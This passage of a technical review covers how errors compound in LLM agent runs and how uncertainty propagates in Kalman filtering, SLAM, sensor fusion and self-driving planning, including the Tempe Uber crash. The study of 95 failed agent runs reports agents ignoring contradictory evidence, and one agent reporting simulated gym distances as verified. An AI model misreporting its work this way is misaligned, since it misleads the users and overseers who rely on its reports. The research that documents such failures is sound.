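METR's data record whether each attempt passed or failed, but not when it failed. The curve compares attempts at ten-minute tasks with those at ten-hour tasks. The "hazard at hour five" therefore describes how success differs between five-hour tasks and slightly longer ones, not the risk an agent faces five hours into a job.

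The time a person needs for a task is also a poor guide to the number of steps. Khanal and colleagues found that document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. If the longer tasks in a suite involve fewer risky decisions per hour, the fitted hazard will fall even if the risk per decision is constant.

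Mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect, as Ord noted in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 1% at every step and the other half 10%. The average hazard at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, 82% of the runs on easy tasks have survived but only 12% of those on hard tasks, so the average hazard among the survivors is 2.2%. After 40 steps it is 1.2%. The average falls because most runs on hard tasks have already failed, even though the hazard of each task stays the same.

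Mixing easy and hard tasks can even hide a rising hazard. Suppose the hazard on each task doubles linearly over the first 20 steps, from 1% to 2% on the easy tasks and from 10% to 20% on the hard ones. The average hazard among runs that have not yet failed still falls, from 5.5% to 2.9%. A Weibull shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a constant or rising hazard on every task.

An operator who can't tell easy tasks from hard ones would still be right to trust a run more after 20 clean steps, because the task is probably an easy one. But operators seldom know whether the steps were clean. An agent that has been running for an hour may already have made an error that these curves would count as a failure.

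### Errors that lead to more errors

The clearest evidence that mistakes raise later risk comes from an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters answered without written reasoning, and all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

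Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so an old mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on. To find out why, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but planted errors lowered their accuracy too. Task difficulty can't explain the drop from planted errors, because only the history changed.

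The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This limits how far the result applies to agents that reason before each action. Removing old turns from the context also reduced the effect, but telling models to check their previous answers did not reliably help. On a version of the task with all the words in a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, or an average hazard of about one in 10,000 per addition.

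To study more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld looked like this kind of repetition, though they acknowledge that judging the steps of such tasks is subjective.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for a similar pattern in ordinary agent runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and technical tasks that take about 20 turns each. In these runs, 22 models had attempted each of 108 tasks three times. Lee focused on the 515 combinations of model and task with both successes and failures, which keeps the model's ability and the task's difficulty fixed. For each task, he listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family, and called any other tool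 "off-canonical". After one off-canonical call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-canonical too, against a base rate of 18.1%.

Calling an unusual tool is not necessarily a mistake, though. An agent that takes a valid but less common route may need several unusual calls to finish it, and those calls would cluster in the same way. Successful runs showed almost as much clustering as failed ones (20.7 points against 24.7). Lee also accepts that something else about a run could cause both the unusual calls and the failure. His result is good evidence that deviations persist within a run but weaker evidence that they cause failures.

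Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, varied the number of steps directly. Nine models, mostly small or old by the time of the study, attempted four families of artificial tasks in 10,664 runs. Of three curves fitted to the decline in success, a constant hazard fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task family. But in the one family where agents chose their own tool calls, to follow a hidden chain of links, some of the stronger models declined faster than a constant hazard would predict. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% of the time with 16. Under a constant hazard, 87% at eight links would become about 75% at 16. These rates are noisy. All are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs each, and one smaller model did better with 16 links than with four.

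Mittal also reports that average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But average accuracy can fall even when the hazard is constant, because the average includes runs that have already gone wrong, and Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from an error. For example, one wrong account balance can make every later balance wrong. To measure the hazard, we have to look only at runs with no errors so far.

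The ALFWorld runs by Lin and colleagues allow a rough check of that kind. The share of clean prefixes was 62.2% at 20 steps and 27.4% at 50, which implies that the hazard of a first wrong step averaged about 2.3% per step over the first 20 steps and 2.7% over the next 30. The rise is small, and it may be due to harder games if they produced more of the long runs.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a sharper decline in success when they made tasks longer by adding or combining subtasks. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success mostly held up or declined slowly at first, then dropped steeply once the tasks had more than a few subtasks. But an added subtask can require several extra actions and keeping track of other goals, so the drop may come from harder steps as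 well as accumulated errors.

### When success falls faster than expected

If the segments of a task are independent and equally risky, the success rate on a task four times as long should be the short task's rate raised to the fourth power. Khanal and colleagues tested this with ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, sorted into four groups by how long they take a human, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. They concluded that success rates fall faster than predicted because errors are positively correlated.

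Success rates in the paper's two examples do fall faster than a constant hazard predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% on long ones, but its actual rate was 22.2%. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks, which predicts 28.6% on medium ones, but its actual rate was 12.1%. Across all ten models, six did worse than predicted on medium tasks, but eight did better than predicted on long tasks, including Mistral Nemo. Average success across all the models then stopped falling, at 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones. That looks more like a steep early drop in success followed by a falling hazard.

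Positive correlation between steps could not explain a shortfall even if all ten models had fallen short of the prediction, because it raises the chance that every step succeeds when the step probabilities are held fixed. Success can fall faster than predicted only if later steps are riskier even when the earlier ones have succeeded, or if the longer tasks have harder steps.

Khanal and colleagues report another result that fits the second possibility better than their own explanation. The share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before the agent completed even the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Correlation with earlier subtasks can't explain a failure on the first one, so the opening subtasks of the long tasks were probably harder.

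### What recovery does to the hazard

Many runs spend a long time between working and failed, with a mistake that the agent could still correct. The discussion so far has left out this state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run recovers with probability r, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

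They set q to 3% and b to 5% as an illustration, not from measurements. Without recovery, every contamination is eventually fatal, after 20 steps on average. If r is 25%, a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering and a 5% chance of failing at each step, so only one contamination in six is fatal.

| Chance of error per step (q) | Chance of recovery per step (r) | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
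|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 1.5% | 0% | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 3% | 5% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 3% | 25% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Wang, Wen and colleagues give the first and last rows, in rounded form, and the middle two come from the same equations. With these settings, a 5% chance of recovery per step helps as much as halving the error rate. In the first row, more than half of the runs still going after 100 steps contain an uncorrected mistake, so survival can be misleading.

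The model also produces a rising hazard, even though its probabilities never change. A clean run can't fail in a single step, so the hazard starts at zero. Without recovery, it reaches 1.7% after 20 steps and 2.8% after 100, because a growing share of the surviving runs is contaminated. With r at 25%, it levels off at about 0.5% within roughly ten steps. Hidden mistakes that take a while to cause failure are therefore enough to make the hazard rise, even if the agent doesn't get worse with time.

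### Ninety-five failed runs

To see where such mistakes begin, Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, nearly all answering research questions. For each run, a language model, Claude, followed a written protocol to identify the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. Nobody measured its agreement with human annotators using the same protocol. The only outside check used 88 runs in which people had earlier marked the decisive mistake, and Claude placed the origin within one step of that mark in 52 of them.

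In those 88 runs, faults typically occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through, and became visible much later. Of the 95 faults, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information and 26% were invented facts or results. Lee found no clear difference in tool use between successful and failed runs until about three-quarters of the way through. Both can be true, since an agent may keep calling the usual tools long after it has written a false belief into its plan.

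In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those 68. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were simulated and still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and there was a response in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the mistake. The design almost guaranteed this apparent recovery rate of zero, because the study included only failed runs and recorded only faults that led to the failure. A mistake that an agent had fully corrected could not have been the recorded fault. Estimating r would require successful runs as well.

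Some failures had little to do with the agents' reasoning. A text search of all 58 runs of Magentic-One, one of the systems, found that the model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of them. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

Claude also judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to avoid the failure in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again.

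## Carrying measurement error forward in tracking and navigation

Each step of a tracker or navigation system produces an estimate that is off by some amount, and the next step starts from that estimate. *Propagation* means passing an estimate's uncertainty into the later estimates that depend on it. The standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960.

### Predict, then correct

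A Kalman filter stores a best estimate x of the state (for example, position and speed) and a covariance matrix P. The diagonal of P holds the variance of each error, and the other entries describe how the errors vary together. The filter alternates between prediction and correction. Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet*, give the standard equations. The prediction is

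x ← Fx

P ← FPFᵀ + Q

where F describes how the state moves and Q is the uncertainty that the movement adds. When a measurement z arrives, the filter corrects its prediction:

ν = z − Hx

S = HPHᵀ + R

W = PHᵀS⁻¹

x ← x + Wν

P ← P − WSWᵀ

H converts a state into the expected sensor reading, and R is the covariance of the sensor's noise. The *innovation* ν is the difference between the actual and predicted readings, and S is its predicted covariance. The gain W sets how far the estimate moves towards the actual reading.

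Suppose a robot in a corridor estimates its position as 10 m, with a variance of 3 m². It drives 5 m, and wheel slip adds a variance of 1 m², so the predicted position is 15 m with a variance of 4 m². A beacon with a variance of 1 m² then gives a reading of 17 m. The innovation is 2 m, its variance S is 4 + 1 = 5 m², and the gain is 4/5 = 0.8. The new estimate is 15 + 0.8 × 2 = 16.6 m, with a variance of 4 − 0.8² × 5 = 0.8 m², or a standard deviation of about 0.9 m. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, gets the same variance by adding the inverse variances (1/4 + 1/1 = 1.25) and inverting the sum (1/1.25 = 0.8). If the robot keeps repeating this drive and measurement, the variance after each reading settles at about 0.62 m².

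The equations for P do not use the readings. A reading of 170 m would have moved the estimate to 139 m and left the variance at 0.8. The reported uncertainty therefore depends only on the assumptions behind F, H, Q and R.

*Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) lists the conditions under which the filter is optimal. Motion and measurement must be linear, and the noise must be Gaussian and white, with a known covariance. "White" means that the noise at each moment is independent of the noise at every other moment. The standard equations also assume that motion noise and sensor noise are independent of each other and of the error in the starting estimate. They allow errors in the estimates to be correlated, and P keeps track of those correlations.

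### One hundred moves

Suppose a robot makes 100 moves and each is off by about 1 cm. If the errors are independent, their variances add up to 100 cm², so the final position has a spread of 10 cm. If the robot's wheels are slightly larger than its software assumes, so every move is 1 cm too long, the errors add up to 100 cm.

Cases in between follow from the variance of a sum. For n errors with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the total has variance

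nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, the spread after 100 moves is 33 cm. A correlation that small would be easy to miss in a test of a few moves. Positive dependence increases the spread because errors in the same direction add up, while independent errors partly cancel. When steps could only pass or fail, it instead raised the chance of a flawless run.

A filter can handle a constant bias if the designer adds the bias to the state as one more unknown, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends. P then records that a robot with a large bias is probably also far from where it should be. Suppose each move has 1 cm of independent noise plus a shared unknown bias with a standard deviation of 1 cm. After 100 moves, a single position fix accurate to 1 cm cuts the uncertainty about the bias from 1 cm to 0.1 cm, and the filter can use this better estimate on later moves. This method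 only works for errors the designer thought of.

### Testing the reported error

A filter is *consistent* if its errors average zero and are no larger than its covariance implies. Two statistics test this, and *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains why both follow a chi-squared distribution when the filter is well tuned. The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) is eᵀP⁻¹e, where e is the true error of the estimate. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) is νᵀS⁻¹ν. For a single quantity, each is the squared error divided by the variance the filter reported. The average NEES should equal the dimension of the state, and the average NIS should equal the dimension of the measurement. NIS needs only the sensor readings, but NEES requires the true state, so engineers mostly compute it in simulation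 or with an external reference system.

In the corridor, the innovation was 2 and S was 5, so the NIS was 4/5 = 0.8. For one dimension, 95% of values should fall below 3.84. A reading of 20 m would have given 25/5 = 5, which is suspicious, but one good reading in 20 also exceeds the limit. Averaging over many readings gives a much more reliable test. The average of 100 values should lie between about 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of cases. An average of 1.8 would show that the readings differ from the filter's predictions by much more than S implies.

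The robot with the shared 1 cm bias has an NEES of about 100 instead of 1 if its filter treats the errors as independent, because the filter reports a standard deviation of 10 cm when the error is 100 cm. *Observability Analysis and Online Calibration of Visual-Inertial-Wheel Odometry for 4WIS4WID Mobile Robots* (2026) reports a milder case from simulations of a robot with four separately steered wheels. The expected NEES was 6. The actual NEES was 3.56 when the filter estimated its own calibration as the robot drove, which is slightly cautious, and 10.39 when the calibration stayed fixed, because the covariance left out the calibration error. In another configuration, five of the 20 runs diverged, and the mean NEES was 170.75 while the median was only 2.03, so a few diverged runs can make the mean a poor guide to the typical run.

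NIS and NEES can also disagree. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) simulates a system that tracks drones with 5G signals. NIS averaged 0.55 against an expected 3, which made the filter look too cautious, but NEES averaged 23.29 against an expected 4, which showed that it was badly overconfident. No change to the assumed sensor noise R could fix both, because a larger R lowers both statistics and a smaller R raises both. A constant sensor bias can produce this pattern. The estimate drifts to agree with the biased readings and the innovations become small, so an operator who monitors NIS alone would miss the error. Detecting it requires comparing the estimate with the truth.

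Even NEES checks the covariances only for the cases included in the calculation. *ModTrack* (2026), a multi-camera tracking system, reports NEES only for tracks that match a real object. An object that the cameras missed has no track, so it doesn't affect the NEES result.

### Certainty from nowhere

In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a robot without a map builds one from landmarks while working out its own position in it. The distance and bearing to a landmark are not linear functions of the robot's position and heading, so the basic Kalman equations don't apply. The extended Kalman filter (EKF) replaces each of these functions with its tangent at the current estimate, then applies the Kalman equations.

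*A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building* (Julier and Uhlmann, 2001) showed that an extended Kalman filter (EKF) can reduce its estimate of uncertainty without receiving any new information. In the simulation, a stationary robot with a heading uncertainty of 5° repeatedly measured the range and bearing of one beacon about 120 m away. These readings give the beacon's position only relative to the robot, so they can't reveal which way the robot faces. Yet the filter's heading variance fell to less than 6% of its starting value, equivalent to an uncertainty of about 1.2°.

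Julier and Uhlmann also simulated a robot driving in circles among five beacons. Its errors stayed within their expected bounds for the first 3,000 time steps, but the map became inconsistent before step 5,000. They suspected that other researchers had missed this because most published experiments lasted only a few hundred steps. The few long ones had used a compass, which makes the inconsistency develop much more slowly.

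Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis, in *Analysis and Improvement of the Consistency of Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM*, traced the fault to where the filter takes its tangents. Shifting or rotating the robot and all its landmarks together changes no reading, so the readings cannot determine three quantities: two coordinates of position and one of heading. A filter that took its tangents at the true state would treat all three as unknowable. The standard EKF takes them at its latest estimate, which moves after every reading, and the paper proves that it then treats only the two coordinates of position as unknowable.

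Their equations give the size of the leak in a simple case. Suppose a stationary robot measures a landmark's relative position twice, each time with an error of σ metres, and the landmark's estimated position moves by d metres in between. The mismatch between the two tangents acts like a compass reading with an error of √2σ/d radians. If σ and d are both 0.5 m, the error is about 81°, so a single reading is nearly worthless. But a long run contains thousands of readings, and the filter adds up the false information from all of them. Assuming a larger σ slows the leak but doesn't stop it, so Huang and colleagues concluded that no amount of noise inflation can repair the filter.

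Their remedy is to compute every tangent from the first available estimate of each quantity and never update it. These tangents are less accurate, but they agree with one another. Huang and colleagues compared the filters over 100 simulated runs in each of two settings, with more sensor noise than usual to make the effect visible:

| Filter | Pose NEES, exploring new ground | Pose NEES, ten loops | Heading error, ten loops |
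|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EKF | 8.05 | 12.79 | 0.110 rad |
| First-estimate tangents | 4.07 | 3.68 | 0.082 rad |
| Tangents at the true state | 4.16 | 3.05 | 0.079 rad |

A pose has three dimensions, so a consistent filter's expected NEES is 3. At any one moment, the NEES summed over 100 runs has 300 degrees of freedom, so a consistent filter's average should lie between 2.54 and 3.50 in 95% of cases. The table's figures are also averaged over time, which should bring a consistent filter even closer to 3. The remedy removes most of the overconfidence, but not all. On new ground, even the filter with perfect tangents is overconfident, so false heading information can't be the only cause.

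Later designs reach the same goal in other ways. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) keeps the latest estimate for the tangents but measures errors in a frame that moves with that estimate, and proves that the filter cannot gain information in the unknowable directions. *Affine EKF* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a filter to respect those directions. It also notes that iterated and unscented filters, which linearise more accurately, had not prevented the problem, and that the problem also affects legged robots and camera-based navigation. *Learned Uncertainty Calibration for Visual Inertial Localization* (2021) found the same pattern in real camera data, where the position estimates were good but their covariances were systematically wrong.

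### Counting the same evidence twice

False certainty can also arise when every filter is sound on its own. Suppose two cars each estimate the position of the same cyclist, and each estimate has a variance of 1 m². If the errors are independent, combining the estimates gives a variance of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. But the cars may use the same map, the same satellite signals or the same detection software. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average of the two estimates has a variance of

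(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/4 = 0.95

The second car has added almost no information, but the naive calculation gives about half the true variance. Voting among models has the same weakness if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

The problem is worse when a car's own estimate comes back to it. If the first car sends its estimate to the second, which sends it back, and the first treats it as new evidence, the first car's calculated variance falls from 1 to 0.5. After five such exchanges it is 1/32, although no car has taken a new measurement of the cyclist.

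The cars could account for the correlation if it were known. A single filter accounts for correlations through the off-diagonal entries of P, and in SLAM it needs one for every pair of landmarks. Julier and Uhlmann note that the best SLAM algorithm needs computing resources that grow with the square of the map's size. A fleet of vehicles would also have to record which estimates had influenced which others, and that is seldom practical.

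### Fusing without knowing the correlation

Julier and Uhlmann had proposed a solution to this problem in 1997, covariance intersection, which finds a variance that is large enough whatever the correlation.

Suppose the two errors e₁ and e₂ have variances A and B, and we combine the estimates with weights k and 1 − k. Write a = ke₁ and b = (1 − k)e₂. The squared error of the result is a² + b² + 2ab, and the unknown correlation affects only the last term. For any ω between 0 and 1, a square can't be negative, so

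(a√((1 − ω)/ω) − b√(ω/(1 − ω)))² ≥ 0

Multiplying this out gives an upper limit on 2ab. Putting that limit into the squared error gives

(a + b)² ≤ a²/ω + b²/(1 − ω)

On average, the right-hand side is k²A/ω + (1 − k)²B/(1 − ω). This is exactly the variance we would calculate for two independent estimates with variances A/ω and B/(1 − ω). We can therefore inflate the two variances and then combine the estimates as if they were independent:

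1/P = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

x = P(ωx₁/A + (1 − ω)x₂/B)

The same argument works for covariance matrices, with inverses in place of the fractions. Designers usually choose ω to minimize the trace or determinant of P.

For the two cars, setting ω = 0.5 inflates both variances to 2 and gives a combined variance of 1. This is safe at a correlation of 0.9, where the true combined variance is 0.95. Combining an estimate with an echoed copy of itself is also safe, because the variance stays at 1.

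The drawback of covariance intersection is excess caution. If the two errors were in fact independent, it would give a variance of 1, twice the true value of 0.5. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method treats all its inputs as totally correlated and can't use any independent information in them. With a single quantity, it never does better than the more precise of its two inputs.

Covariance intersection does better when the estimates are accurate in different directions. Suppose one car locates the cyclist with a variance of 1 along the road and 9 across it, and the other with a variance of 9 along and 1 across. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, so the total variance falls from 10 to 3.6. Assuming independence would give 0.9 in both directions.

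Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the smallest safe bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. This does not necessarily hold for three or more estimates. If the correlation is partly known, split covariance intersection, the subject of *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025), can give a smaller bound by inflating only the part of each error that the estimates might share. If half of each car's variance is known to come from its own sensor noise, the inflated variance is 0.5 + 0.5/0.5 = 1.5 instead of 2, and the combined variance is 0.75.

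All of these guarantees depend on A and B being large enough. Covariance intersection protects against an unknown correlation, but it doesn't correct for a sensor whose reported error is too small.

### Neural networks as sensors

In many newer systems, a neural network supplies each measurement and its covariance. *TLIO* (2020) was an early example. Its network used accelerometer and gyroscope data to estimate how far a pedestrian had moved, and an EKF used the network's covariance as R. This tracked people better than any fixed covariance the researchers tried, but it also made the filter depend on the network's estimate of its own errors.

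That judgement is often poor, partly because engineers usually train the networks on the squared error of the estimate. As *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) points out, this doesn't test whether the covariance is too large or too small. *GINIO* (2026), on motion tracking from inertial sensors, compared two kinds of covariance output trained on squared error and found that one was far too cautious and the other overconfident. A planner that uses an overconfident covariance to decide how much room to leave will often leave too little.

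Training on likelihood, which penalises a wrong covariance directly, doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *VeloBins*, Azhari, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn that a network trained this way can still be overconfident, which makes the filter less consistent. Their network, which estimates a drone's velocity, divides the range of possible speeds into bins and assigns each bin a probability. During training, the target distribution is as wide as the network's current error, so the network learns to spread out its probability when its errors are large. In tests on four sets of flight data, this made the filter more consistent than ordinary regression or likelihood training did.

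Learned filters have also had trouble with real driving data. KalmanNet, an earlier filter that uses a neural network to choose the gain W, worked well in simulation, but with automotive radar it was less accurate and less stable than a conventional filter. It also doesn't output a covariance. Mehrfard and colleagues, mostly at Mercedes-Benz, added a covariance output and separate modules for radar, lidar and cameras. On two public driving datasets, their filter tracked road users more accurately and stably than KalmanNet and came closer to the performance of classical filters.

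Engineers often multiply a network's covariance by a constant before the filter uses it. *ALIVE-LIO* (2026), which combines laser scans with a learned velocity, does this because the network can't detect when its output has drifted from the rest of the system. But the raw covariances behaved differently across recordings, so no single constant can be right for all of them. Learned covariances can still be useful without being exact. *CoCo-InEKF* (2026) used a network to estimate how firmly a legged robot's feet were planted. On 100 simulated dance motions, its filter was at least as consistent as one that received the true contact states.

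Even a perfectly calibrated network can make a filter overconfident. In the drone system of Azhari and colleagues, the filter's prediction and the network's measurement use the same accelerometer and gyroscope readings. One faulty reading can therefore affect both, but the filter treats their errors as independent. Networks of this kind also work on windows of recent data, so successive estimates will probably have similar errors if their windows overlap. Suppose ten velocity estimates each have a correctly stated variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Their average has a variance of 0.55, but a filter that assumes independence would calculate 0.1.

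## Passing uncertainty from perception to planning in self-driving cars

A tracker's error estimate helps a self-driving car only if the software that plans the car's path uses it. Many cars divide the work among five modules (detection, tracking, prediction, planning and control), and each module often passes on only its best guess.

### One pedestrian, five modules

Suppose a woman is walking towards the kerb ahead of the car. The detector finds her in the camera images and laser points, the tracker follows her from one moment to the next, and the predictor forecasts where she will be in a few seconds. The planner then picks a path and speed for the car, and the controller carries them out.

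| Module | Receives | Outputs | What a best guess leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Camera images, laser points | Boxes with labels | The chance that a faint object is real, and the other possible labels |
| Tracking | Boxes from each moment | Position, speed and history of each object | The error in position and speed, and other ways to match the boxes |
| Prediction | Histories and a map | Future paths | Less likely paths, and the spread around each path |
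| Planning | Future paths | A path and speed for the car | How close the runner-up was |
| Control | The planned path and speed | Steering and braking | Nothing, since no module follows |

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces many of these losses to yes-or-no decisions. The detector deletes boxes below a confidence cutoff, and the tracker keeps only one way of matching new boxes to old ones. If the cutoff is 50%, the detector drops an object with a 49% chance of being real and passes on one with a 51% chance as if it were certain. If the tracker confuses two people who cross paths, the predictor gets a history that mixes their movements.

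A predictor that ignores the tracker's error range makes forecasts that are too narrow. Suppose the tracker's estimates of the woman's position and speed are off by about 0.3 m and 0.3 m/s. After four seconds, the speed error produces a position error of 1.2 m. If her own changes of pace add another 0.5 m and the errors are independent, the forecast should have a spread of √(0.3² + 1.2² + 0.5²), or about 1.3 m. A predictor that treats the track as exact will give a spread of 0.5 m.

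Giving the planner only the most likely path can do more harm. If there is a 70% chance that a pedestrian will stop at the kerb and a 30% chance that she will step out, a planner that receives only the first path has no reason to slow the car.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car was travelling at about 45 mph. Its system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never accurately classified her as a pedestrian. At that speed, a car covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds and can stop in about 30 metres by braking hard.

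Uber's self-driving software could not label anyone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, IEEE Spectrum reported in *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. It switched between labelling the woman the car hit as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and used the label to predict her path. When the label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software expected her to continue along the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, and 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her as if she were standing still.

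Each change of label also erased Herzberg's tracking history, according to *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A tracker needs that history to measure speed. If each position reading is off by 0.2 m, two readings a tenth of a second apart give a speed with an error of √2 × 0.2/0.1, or about 2.8 m/s, twice walking pace. Readings two seconds apart reduce the error to 0.14 m/s. Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but after each reset the system had almost no evidence that she was.

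The system planned to steer around the woman, but moments later it relabelled her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan. Uber had disabled the car's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

Passing probabilities instead of a single label would have reduced the effect of each change in classification. With 40% on "bicycle", 35% on "vehicle" and 25% on "other", a forecast could have combined the paths predicted for all three, and a shift of a few percentage points would have changed it only slightly. But none of those paths crossed the road, and the software could not assign any probability to "pedestrian" where she was walking. Passing uncertainty along can't add a possibility that the designers left out. Keeping her tracking history would probably have helped more, because her sideways movement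 didn't depend on the label.

Human supervision also failed. Fortune (2019) reported that the operator was watching a video, and that Uber had cut back to one operator per car less than five months earlier. Uber estimated that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Feeding tracker error into the forecast

Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) cite the Tempe crash in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* as a reason to pass perception uncertainty on to later modules. They added the tracker's covariance to the inputs of Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts several possible paths for each road user.

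This was not enough by itself, because of how the network learns. Training rewards it for giving a high probability to the position that the road user actually reached, and the best possible score comes from putting all the probability exactly there. The network therefore learns to make narrow forecasts whatever the tracker's covariance. To counter this, Ivanovic and colleagues added a penalty for the distance between the forecast and a normal distribution that is centred on the true position and has the tracker's covariance. They used the Bhattacharyya distance. In one dimension, when both distributions have the same centre, it is

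D = ½ ln((σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2σ₁σ₂))

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the forecast and the tracker. If the tracker reports 0.5 m and the forecast 0.1 m, the penalty is 0.48. If they agree, it is zero.

Ivanovic and colleagues tested the method on recorded traffic in Boston and Singapore, with a real detector and tracker supplying the inputs. The table shows how often vehicles were inside the forecast regions three seconds ahead:

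| Forecast | Within 1 standard deviation | Within 2 | Within 3 | Final position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated | 39% | 86% | 99% | – |
| Trajectron++ | 4% | 15% | 21% | 3.66 m |
| Trained on the penalty alone | 66% | 87% | 95% | 3.13 m |
| Trained on both terms | 36% | 55% | 67% | 3.09 m |

Training on both terms made the forecasts more accurate and far less overconfident than those of Trajectron++. But a third of the vehicles still ended up outside a region that should have held 99% of them. Training on the penalty alone gave better coverage in the wider regions, but the forecasts went out of lanes and across pavements.

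The method also depends on the tracker. If the tracker understates its errors, the penalty will train the predictor to understate its own. The tracker's covariance also describes only the uncertainty about where a car is, not about whether the driver is about to turn.

### Class uncertainty in a closed loop

Better forecasts don't necessarily produce better driving, so researchers measure the driving itself in closed-loop simulation, where each of the car's actions affects what happens next. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on nuPlan, a large planning benchmark. It compares Trajectron++ with HAICU, a 2022 network that has the same design but also takes the detector's class probabilities as input. On a dataset that includes those probabilities, HAICU's forecasts had an average position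 error of 0.63 m over three seconds, against 0.72 m for Trajectron++.

In the driving test, both networks supplied forecasts to the same planner. For each nearby vehicle and each future moment, the planner draws an ellipse that should contain the vehicle's centre with probability p. It enlarges the ellipse to allow for the size of both vehicles and keeps the car's own centre outside. If the forecast has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the ellipse is a circle with radius

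r = σ√(−2 ln(1 − p))

For p = 95%, this is 2.45σ, so a forecast with a σ of 0.5 m adds a margin of 1.2 m. The guarantee holds only if the covariance is right, which is one reason some researchers instead use conformal prediction to set such regions from past errors. The guarantee also covers only one vehicle at one moment. If a plan has ten moments at 95% each, the union bound allows up to a 50% chance of hitting that vehicle.

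Shah and colleagues planned three and eight seconds ahead, and included a baseline that assumes everyone keeps the same speed and direction. Negative log-likelihood measures how little probability a forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better.

| Forecasts | Driving score, 3 s | Driving score, 8 s | Position error, 8 s | Negative log-likelihood, 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 | 4.71 m | 3.29 |
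| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 | 5.70 m | 1.95 |
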